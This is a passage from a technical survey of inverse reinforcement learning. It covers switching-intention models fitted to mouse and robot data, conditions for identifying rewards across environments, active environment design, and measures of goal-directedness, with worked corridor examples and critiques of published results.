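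The method recovered two reward maps from 200 similar trajectories by thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water and the other with a high reward at the entrance. Water was worth more at first, but after about six seconds the entrance was worth more. The fit to withheld trajectories levelled off at two maps, and a third map only repeated the water one. The mice that were not thirsty also had a "home" map, along with an "explore" map that rewarded many nodes but not the entrance.

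All the trajectories share the same weights at each second, so the researchers first had to select trajectories that unfolded in similar ways. The shared weights also make it hard to tell whether any individual mouse changed gradually. If half the mice abruptly turned for home at five seconds and the other half at seven, the average would still decline in stages, and a smooth curve could fit it. Ashwood and colleagues also warn that a single decision may give no evidence of which goal is active, as with the first two moves in the corridor.

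Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argued for abrupt changes. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the agent follows one of K reward functions at a time, called intentions. (This K is a number, unrelated to the side cell.) A Markov chain governs the changes, as in the corridor calculation, except that the switching probabilities are also unknown. HIQL estimates everything by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden intentions and refitting the model to those guesses:

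1. Working forwards and then backwards through each trajectory, compute the probability that each intention was active at each move.
2. Set the switching probabilities to match the expected number of changes between each pair of intentions.
3. For each intention, sample moves in proportion to its probability at each move, and fit a reward to the sample.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

With enough walks, this lets us estimate the switching probability instead of assuming it. Suppose the corridor agent makes the same detour ten times, and the two candidate intentions are K and the exit. In the best-fitting chain, the agent starts with K as its goal, keeps it with probability 2/3 after each move, and never changes goal again once it has switched to the exit. The sequence of goals then has probability (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27, so each walk favours the change of goal over a slip by 36 × 4/27,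 or about 5.3 to 1. Ten walks favour it by about 19 million to 1. As before, an agent that habitually looks into side cells would produce the same data.

The ambiguity described earlier also affects the reward-fitting step. HIQL finds the rewards by solving linear equations that leave one number free in every state. The smallest least-squares solution sets that number so that the rewards of the actions in each state average zero. A reward for being at the water, whatever the mouse does there, has a positive average, so this solution can't represent it directly and instead assigns it to the actions that lead to the water. With K intentions, each of the K reward functions has this ambiguity.

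Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions for the thirsty mice using the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. They named the intentions "thirsty", which led the mice to the water, and "tired", which led them back to the entrance. Mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the other way round. HIQL predicted withheld moves better than the smooth model, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that the change between intentions is more abrupt than gradual.

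The two methods in that comparison differ in more than how they model the transition. HIQL's rewards can depend on actions, while the smooth model's depend only on the node, and the two methods fit their rewards differently. In a simulated grid, HIQL did better even when both methods had only one intention, and so no switching to model. The researchers also ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the run that scored best on the test data, which biases its result upward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) has since returned to rewards that vary continuously, so the question of how to model the transition remains open.

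Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at any time. The working spout changed after a mouse had done well for a while. The information criterion allowed either two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because that made more biological sense. Mice chose the working spout 86% of the time under the intention labelled "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration". Under "exploration", a mouse consistently switched spouts from one trial to the next, whether or not it had just got water. This could be a way of seeking information, as the name suggests, but we can also describe it as alternating between the spouts, without referring to a goal.

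In a simple Markov chain, the probability of switching intentions doesn't depend on where the animal is. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduce SWIRL, a model in which the probability of the next intention depends on the animal's state as well as its current intention. A mouse can therefore be more likely to lose interest in water when it is at the water port. SWIRL also lets the reward within each intention depend on the last few states. They report that it outperforms models without this history on simulated and animal data. But the computation grows quickly with the length of the history, since using the last two nodes of the labyrinth instead of one raises the number of states from 127 to 127², or 16,129.

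Neuroscientists have long used switching models that divide movement into segments, each with its own rule for what happens next. These models don't include rewards. Ke and colleagues point out that SWIRL without history reduces to such a model when every action has a definite result and each result comes from only one action. A good division of behaviour into segments therefore doesn't show that each segment has a goal, because a sequence of habits could fit the behaviour equally well.

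### A recurrent network for switching

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network that processes a trajectory step by step and keeps a running summary of it. The method, PRISM, can in principle learn that an agent gives up after repeated setbacks, without anyone specifying how much history matters.

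At each step i, the network outputs a weight f_k(i) for each intention k, and the weights sum to 1. Each intention also has a reward function r_k and a Boltzmann policy π_k. Fitting them again uses expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with initial rewards and network parameters.
2. For each step, compute how far each intention is responsible for the observed action: w_k(i) = f_k(i) π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ f_j(i) π_j(a_i | s_i), summing over the intentions j.
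3. Train the network to output these responsibilities, with optional penalties for rapid switching.
4. Refit each reward by the same linear equations as in HIQL, weighting every step by that intention's responsibility.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimates settle.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the network and the rewards can be fitted separately in each round without approximation. Given the observed trajectory and the current parameters, the responsibilities at different steps are independent, so the method needs no forward and backward passes. Unlike the corridor calculation, it has no explicit term that discourages switching, so any tendency to stick with an intention has to come from the network's memory or the penalties.

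The researchers first tried PRISM on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. The agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid towards a goal, and the counter, c, goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. The agent's chance of switching to its other goal, returning to the start, is 0.15c, up to 0.9. The counter resets after a switch. PRISM predicted withheld moves best, and the switches it inferred followed the build-up of frustration.

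They also measured the value error of the recovered policies, which they say was lowest for PRISM under both intentions. Their own detailed results contradict this:

| Method | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Same reward-fitting method, one intention | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single-reward method did best on the "goal" intention. Splitting the data improved recovery of the "abandon" intention but made recovery of the "goal" intention slightly worse. This could happen if the single reward mostly reflects the more common intention.

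For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings of the ten thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. With three intentions, PRISM had an average held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per move, PRISM gave the observed moves a typical probability of about 52% and SWIRL about 48%, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. The researchers named the intentions "water", "home" and "explore". They say that the same modes appear in the work of Ashwood and colleagues, but the "explore" map there came from the mice that were not thirsty.

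They also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. An image-recognition network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the frames into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases the researchers called "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". In the examples they show, the boundaries are sharp and look sensible for different objects.

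In both cases, the researchers had to choose the number of intentions themselves. The held-out log-likelihood kept rising:

| Number of intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The text describes a plateau in the labyrinth from four intentions onwards. The gains get smaller, but going from three intentions to six still improves the score by 0.125, more than the 0.08 that separates PRISM from SWIRL. For the robot, Sheng and colleagues stopped at four intentions because adding more produced very short segments that they could not name. This is a reasonable way to choose a readable summary, but it is weak evidence that the robot has exactly four goals, because the researchers chose the number by whether they could name the segments.

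A more serious concern is that the scores may overstate how well the method predicts behaviour. In the gridworld and the labyrinth, the network takes the current state and action as input at each step, so it uses the action to weight the intentions that are supposed to predict that action. This matters little if the goal is only to label past behaviour.

This can make a large difference in cell 3 of the corridor. Suppose there are two intentions, K and the exit, and the network has no information about which is active. It should give each a weight of one half. Going up then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.4625, and so does going right. But a network with access to the action can put all its weight on K after an upward move and on the exit after a move to the right. Both moves then score 0.9. The scores for the five possible actions add up to 1.875, so they aren't probabilities,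 and the network hasn't predicted the action.

Training can push the network in this direction. Suppose the policies are fixed and the network can reproduce the responsibilities exactly. One upward move multiplies the odds in favour of K by 36, so even odds become 36 to 1. The network learns those odds, and in the next round the same move raises them to 1,296 to 1. The penalties for rapid switching limit this effect in the labyrinth, but the researchers set them to zero in their other experiments.

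Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the held-out log-likelihood. If they calculated it from the network's weights and the intentions' policies in the obvious way, the score has this flaw and the comparison with SWIRL is unfair. The flaw would also help explain why adding intentions keeps improving the fit, because each new intention adds another policy that the network can weight using the action it has already received as input. Feeding the network only the current state and earlier actions would remove the problem.

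### One reward with a memory

The corridor walk has a third explanation, which involves no slip or change of goal. As the first section showed, an agent that is rewarded at the exit only if it holds the key takes the same walk under one fixed reward, provided that the state records whether the agent has the key. All six moves serve this reward, so the walk has probability 0.9⁶, the same as under "K, then the exit". Because the goal never changes, this explanation incurs no penalty for switching. The observer cannot use the walk to choose between these two explanations, so any preference has to come from the prior.

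This equivalence holds for any of the switching models. The state can include whatever determines the active goal, such as holding the key, the frustration count or the time since the last drink. If the goal changes at random, the state can also include a label for the goal itself. The rule for changing goals then becomes part of the environment's transition probabilities, and the agent follows one fixed policy in the larger set of states. If that policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the formula that Cao and colleagues proved for entropy-regularised agents gives a single fixed reward that reproduces it exactly.

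Šošić and colleagues arrive at the same choice by considering a rational agent that knows its environment, in a world whose rules don't change. If the agent's policy seems to vary over time, either its reward is changing or its decisions depend on something the observer's description of the state leaves out. An observer who records the key will see a consistent agent, but one who doesn't will see a change of goal in cell 3. The number of goals an agent appears to have therefore depends partly on how the observer describes the state.

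SWIRL falls between these two descriptions. Because its switching probabilities can depend on the cell, it can learn that an agent seeking the key always changes its goal after leaving cell 3. The change then does not lower the walk's probability, so each repeated walk supports a change of goal over a slip by the full 36 to 1 instead of 5.3 to 1. The hidden intention in effect records whether the agent has the key.

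The labyrinth behaviour can be reinterpreted in the same way. A mouse that goes to the water and then back to the entrance may have stopped wanting water, or it may have wanted the same things throughout but valued water little just after a drink. Even a mouse that is still thirsty has a reason to leave the port, because of the 90-second limit on the water supply. All of these methods label the trip to the water as one intention and the return as another, which describes the behaviour fairly but doesn't show whether the mouse's underlying reward changed.

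The two kinds of model differ in how far ahead the agent looks. In HIQL and PRISM, the agent plans as if its current intention would last forever, and in the smooth model of Ashwood and colleagues, it plans as if its current weights would never change. An agent with one fixed reward and a memory can plan for what comes after the subgoal. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 2, with keys in cells 1 and 4 but none in K. An agent whose current intention is only to get a key goes left, since that key is one step away, and then needs four more moves to reach the exit. An agent rewarded at the exit for holding a key goes right, picks one up on the way, and reaches the exit in three moves. The simple versions of the two explanations therefore predict different first moves, although an action-dependent reward could be contrived to make the fixed-reward agent go left.

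## Collecting observations that separate rival goals

Placing keys in cells 1 and 4 separated two explanations that both fit the original walk. Changing the environment can also narrow the feasible reward set when watching longer in the same corridor would not. This assumes, for now, that the observer also knows the planner. Otherwise Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and new environments alone can't determine the reward.

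### One changed connection

Suppose two reward functions for a corridor without a key both give 1 per step at the exit, and the second also gives 0.8 per step in cell 4. An optimal agent walks straight to the exit under either one. Under the second, staying in cell 4 forever is worth 8, but moving on to the exit is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

If we now build a wall between cells 4 and 5 and open a passage that leads left from cell 1 to the exit, the exit is four moves from cell 4.

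| Choice in cell 4 | Value if only the exit is rewarded | Value if cell 4 is rewarded too |
|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 0 | 8 |
| Walk round to the exit | 6.561 | 7.361 |

When started in cell 4, the first agent leaves and the second stays. The observer has to start the agent there to tell which one it is, because both agents still head for the exit from every other cell.

The test gives one inequality for x, the value of cell 4 per step. Staying is worth 10x and leaving is worth x + 6.561, so the agent stays if x is more than 0.729. If the way round took m moves through cells worth nothing, the threshold would be 0.9^(m − 1). Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze, where an agent always walks to one square but may also value another. Rearranging the walls shows that the agent prefers the second square when it is at most 4 steps away and the first square is at least 11 steps away.

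### Two environments with the same reward

An agent that makes mistakes at a known rate provides equations instead of inequalities. For an entropy-regularised agent, the policy fixes the reward once we choose a value for each state. Suppose the observer sees the same agent in two environments, or two agents with the same reward. Each environment gives its own formula for that reward, and setting the two formulas equal gives

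v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) − λ log π₁(a | s).

The observer knows everything here except the values v₁ and v₂. There is one equation for each state and action, but only two unknowns for each state. The corridor has 30 equations and 12 unknowns.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if v₁ or v₂ is constant in every solution when the right-hand side is zero. They prove that with such a pair, either the observer can recover the reward up to a constant, or no single reward explains both policies. The second outcome would show that the agent's reward had changed between environments, or that the model of its planning was wrong.

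Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a condition that a computer can easily check. They put the coefficients of the unknowns into a matrix with one row per equation. With two environments and n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because the constant can't be determined. A third environment adds n unknowns, so the required rank becomes 3n − 1.

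For the corridor without a key, the required rank is 11. The table shows the rank achieved by pairing the original corridor with different second environments.

| Second environment | Rank | Free numbers left, besides the constant |
|---|---|---|
| The same corridor again | 6 | 5 |
| Wall between cells 4 and 5, passage from cell 1 to the exit | 8 | 3 |
| Same layout, but a random action replaces one action in ten | 11 | 0 |
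| Same layout, but a discount factor of 0.8 | 11 | 0 |

The wall and the passage leave most of the ambiguity in place. Since the agent can stay where it is in both layouts, any shaping that fits both must use the same potentials in both. Each changed connection then shows only that its old and new destinations have equal potentials. The wall shows this for cells 4 and 5, and the passage for cells 1 and 5. Cells 2, 3 and K can still have any potential, so this experiment would not rule out the false peak at cell 3 from the earlier shaping example. Random replacement does better because it changes the result of every action. In a grid of 100 cells where noise sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell, Rolland and colleagues needed only two noise levels, 20% and 40%, to recover the reward up to a constant.

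Changing the discount factor works because shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. A shaping potential of 1 at cell 3 cancels out at 0.9, but at 0.8 each visit to the cell brings a net gain of 0.1, so the agent's behaviour changes. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors identify the reward in exactly those environments where one agent's policy would identify a state-only reward. The corridor is one of these environments because all its cells are linked. An experimenter can't easily make an agent less patient, but can end the walk with probability 1/9 after each step. If the agent knows the walk may end this way, the effect is the same as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8.

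Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 also give a rank of 11, but each visit to cell 3 would then gain only 0.01, and the observer would need far more data to detect it. Cao and colleagues point out that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The computed rank can also be wrong if the observer has estimated the transition probabilities, since tiny errors can make a matrix that fails the condition appear to meet it. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this case that grows with the estimation error.

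The equations also assume that each action earns the same reward in both environments. If the agent dislikes bumping into walls, going right from cell 4 earns less reward once the wall is there, and combining the two sets of equations is a mistake.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Some rewards can't be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that switches itself on and off, and the agent gets a reward of 5 whenever it is lit. Nothing the agent does affects the lamp, so every policy collects the same expected reward from it, and the agent behaves just as it would without that reward.

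Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable whose next value depends only on its current value, no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. Economists call such a variable exogenous, and examples include the weather and stock market fluctuations. The result holds even if the variable follows different rules in different environments.

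The missing information doesn't matter for prediction as long as the lamp stays outside the agent's control, but it would matter a great deal if someone installed a switch. Rolland and colleagues state that an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward if and only if watching the agent there would not shrink the set of feasible rewards. They tested this in a 400-state grid where an exogenous wind pushed the agent about. The reward was never identifiable, but observing agents in four environments with different wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under other wind distributions.

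Their second example was a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies on its own. The rank was 552, short of the 799 required. With the same two environments, assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment) made it exactly identifiable, including the constant.

### An observer who designs the environments

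Amin and Singh ask how quickly an observer could learn the reward if they could choose any transition probabilities they liked. They assume a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment and proceeds as follows:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let one action keep the agent where it is and the other move it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two it likes at least as much. Keep the preferred states and repeat until one is left, which is the best state.
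2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, and the agent then stays there forever.
4. If the agent takes the gamble, raise α, and if it stays, lower α. Halve the remaining range each time, separately for each state.

When the agent is close to indifferent, the reward of the state is about α times the worst reward plus 1 − α times the best. In the corridor, finding the best cell takes three environments and finding the worst takes at most three more. Estimating the rewards of the other four cells to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, takes another seven in total. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

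The procedure can't remove the ambiguity about units, constants and indifferent agents described earlier. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, as distinct from experimental unidentifiability, which further experiments can remove. The procedure doesn't test the planner either, so a reversed planner with the opposite reward would fit just as well.

Few real observers can change the environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, their algorithm computes how much of the feasible set the least informative result would eliminate, then picks the environment where this amount is largest. They prove that this greedy rule can eliminate nearly as much as the best possible strategy with at most a logarithmic factor more experiments.

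They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes where the observer could place walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the difference between a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 0. With a single maze, even the best of many settings left an error above 5.

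### When the agent's picture of the world is unknown

All of these methods assume that the agent knows how each new environment works. An agent that hasn't noticed the new passage from cell 1 won't walk round to the exit, whatever it wants. Bellot and colleagues drop this assumption and ask what an observer can still predict. Unlike the usual observer in IRL, theirs can see the utility that the agent obtains as well as its decisions and their effects. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, the set of causal relationships that the agent uses to judge its options.

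Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each decision there. The agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

The main example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types that the observer can't distinguish. Two types naturally have good blood pressure and three have poor blood pressure. The system is grounded, so it correctly predicts how often patients recover with each treatment and how recovery relates to blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two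 world models that make the same predictions for all the existing data but different predictions for the new patients.

| Type | Natural blood pressure | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
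| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |

Under the first model, one type in five recovers with A and four in five recover with B, so the system chooses B. Under the second model, four types in five recover with A and two in five recover with B, so it chooses A. The observer has no data that could show which model the system uses.

The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's own model. The only patients observed with good blood pressure are the two types who have it naturally. They make up two-fifths of all patients. Both types recover with B, but only one recovers with A. Nobody has seen the other three-fifths with good blood pressure, so a world model can assign them any outcome. The recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 with B, and from 0.2 to 0.8 with A. The lowest possible preference gap for B over A is 0.4 − 0.8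 = −0.4, and the lowest for A over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this calculation. When the agent has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) − (E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

Here Y is the utility, between 0 and 1, and z is the condition that the change will impose on everyone. P_d(z) is how often z occurred naturally under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility when it did. The first term is the lowest average utility d could have after the change, and the bracket is the highest d* could have. If 90% of patients naturally had good blood pressure, and 80% of these recovered with B but only 30% with A, the result would be 0.72 − (0.27 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer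 could rule out A.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. If the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system instead pursues its own proxy for recovery, which is present in at least 90% of patients who recover, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the system detects only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can never rule out any decision.

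These are worst cases over all the world models that fit the data, and some may be far-fetched. An observer who can justify assumptions about causes gets tighter bounds. More varied data also helps. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent grounded in several environments is more tightly constrained. Giving the second drug to some patients during training would have provided the missing information.

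### Choosing the next environment

An observer who can make only a few more observations should choose the environment where the remaining hypotheses give the most different predictions of what the agent will do. One way to measure this difference comes from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022). They start with a probability for each candidate reward and find, for every available environment, the compromise policy that loses least on average across those rewards. This policy loses nothing if the same behaviour is best under every candidate, so they choose the environment where it loses most.

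They tried this in mazes with three goal squares and patches of lava, where the observer could move obstacles. In a fixed maze, the agent always went to the nearest goal, so even unlimited data could not reveal the other two. Three chosen mazes, with two walks in each, revealed all three goals and the lava, while randomly generated mazes left some goals undetected. The results on continuous control tasks were mixed. In unseen test environments, choosing the environments gave better results than generating them randomly on two tasks and slightly worse results on the other two.

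Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment that would provide the most information about the parts of the reward that earlier data left uncertain. With 100 random mazes to choose from, their rule needed 20 walks to become as accurate as cycling through the mazes did in 100 walks. The version for which they prove guarantees starts by cycling through the mazes, and it took about 60 walks to catch up with the simpler rule. They also prove that choosing environments well can't remove errors in parts of the reward that no available environment reveals.

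Kleine Buening and colleagues regard an unsolvable maze as a wasted demonstration, and their rule generally avoids such mazes because no policy does much worse than the best one there. But the rule used by Villin and colleagues often picks them. If an entropy-regularised agent can't reach any goal and moves at random, the observer learns that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding. A perfectly optimal agent would not reveal this, because it could break ties arbitrarily.

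Other agents can also be part of the environment that the observer changes. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider rangers trying to learn what poachers want. They prove that in some games, watching the responses to one fixed strategy can leave the observer with a poor plan, however much data they collect. If the observer instead chooses strategies to draw out informative responses, the plan's expected shortfall after K interactions shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

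To apply the rule to the corridor, suppose the observer has seen an optimal agent walk straight to the exit, knows that the exit is worth 1 per step, and is unsure only about the reward in cell 4, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Watching the same corridor again is useless, because the agent would take the same walk under every candidate reward. With the wall in place and a four-move way round, an agent starting in cell 4 will stay there if the cell's reward is above 0.729, as it is for 27% of the candidates. Lengthening the way round to eight moves lowers this threshold to 0.478, which splits the candidates almost evenly. If the agent stays, the reward is between 0.478 and 1, and the best next test is the four-move route, because its threshold is near the middle of that range. If the agent instead goes up to K and remains there, no candidate explains this, and the observer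 needs new hypotheses before choosing another environment.

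## Checking whether a goal explains the behaviour at all

The last test considered only goals as hypotheses. But an IRL method will also return a reward for a thermostat, or for a walker that picks its moves at random. A reward of zero fits any behaviour, and the log-policy reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

Excluding indifferent agents doesn't solve this. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider agents that try to bring about some success event, and let the observer choose both the event and the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. They prove that for every deterministic policy, some choice of event and beliefs makes it the only optimal one. For the corridor walk, the observer can suppose the agent believed that any other move would make success impossible. An observer therefore can't tell whether something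 has goals by checking that its behaviour is optimal for some goal.

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, discusses the same difficulty using a lectern. His "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, then expect it to act accordingly. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The test of a goal is whether it predicts better than an explanation without one, such as the laws of physics.

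### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function combined with a planner that mostly picks the best action for it. Each class contains many members, so the observer averages over them:

M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | device d), and M_g = Σ w_u P(actions | goal u).

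The weights w are prior probabilities. Giving the two classes equal prior probability, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose something in the corridor moves right four times, from cell 1 to cell 5. As before, the possible goals are to be in cell 3, 4, 5 or K, each with a prior of 1/4. The observer doesn't know the agent's error rate ε and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the goal is cell 5, all four moves are correct, and averaging (1 − ε)⁴ over ε gives 1/5. The other goals contribute little, and averaging over all four gives M_g = 0.054. Suppose instead that the thing is a device that ignores its surroundings and takes each of the five actions with a fixed but unknown probability. Averaging over all such devices gives M_d = 1/70, or 0.014. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is now 79%.

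Suppose the devices are instead five simple rules, such as "always go right" and "always go up", with the same unknown error rate. M_d rises to 0.041, and the probability that an agent produced the walk falls to 57%, even though the walk has not changed. The result depends heavily on which devices the observer includes.

Solomonoff's prior avoids a hand-picked list of devices by including every computable device, weighted by 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the device's shortest description. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device's program can then contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. The odds in favour of an agent therefore have an upper limit, however long the observer watches. If the goals are equally unrestricted, the odds in favour of a deterministic device also have a limit, because the device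 can be described as an agent rewarded for doing whatever the device does.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises devices for computing time. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent's planning time is not penalised and so everything may look like an agent. They propose compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description, which is a rather arbitrary fix.

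Their experiments use much smaller classes. A triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, and each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. The devices react to their last action and to what is in front of them. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves under each class. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

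| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Shortest route to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| A 66-step route where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing balloon midway, one fixed goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same walk, goal changes allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

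The shortest route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The inefficient route favours one even more strongly, because reaching that balloon at all takes many correct moves. In the model that allows goal changes, the chance of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1). An observer who left out goal changes would have concluded that a system with two goals had none.

The conclusion about the wall-follower is less certain. Orseau and colleagues consider the description "it wants to avoid walls" but prefer the simple reactive rule. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in the calculation, so the result shows only that the rule predicts the wall-follower's behaviour better than the goal of getting a balloon does.

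For the random walk, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device. But choosing uniformly among four actions for 100 steps scores 100 log 4, or 138.6, which is better than either class achieved. The 92% therefore means only that devices did slightly less badly than agents.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use chance itself as the comparison. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction from supposing that a policy pursues a given utility function U. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals. In an MDP, these are the entropy-regularised policies described earlier, with β = 1/λ measuring how strongly the agent pursues U. If there are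 k actions at each decision, the definition becomes

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ].

The sum is over decisions, and the expectation is over the behaviour of the observed policy π.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going towards the cheese, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has an average log-probability of log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG for obtaining cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

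Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. Reversing the sign of every utility doesn't change it either, since β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore also scores 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it. This mouse is another example of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance.

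MEG is zero for anything the system can't affect, such as the lamp in the corridor. It doesn't separate means from ends. Suppose someone outside the exit feeds the agent if it leaves with the key, and the agent can't affect the food in any other way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent's MEG is then at least as high for leaving with the key as for getting fed.

When the utility function is known, the algorithm works as follows:

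1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards through the decision problem to compute the policy π_β.
3. Subtract the expected utility of π_β from that of the observed policy, and move β in proportion to the difference.
4. Return to step 2 until β settles, then compute how much better π_β predicts the behaviour than chance.

This search over β can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, because every local maximum of the prediction score is also a global maximum. If the observed policy is exactly optimal, the search increases β without bound, but the score approaches a finite limit.

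When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and step 3 also adjusts the network's parameters to improve the prediction. This search may not find the best parameters, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG for any utility function in the class. Both versions require running other policies in the environment, which an observer with only recordings cannot do.

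MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They extended the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG, utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

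Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, since more policies would succeed. As expected, the score for the true reward mostly falls, although it rises slightly at four squares. When the utility function is unknown, the score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goals. In the first row, the network scores below the true reward, which suggests that the search missed a better utility function.

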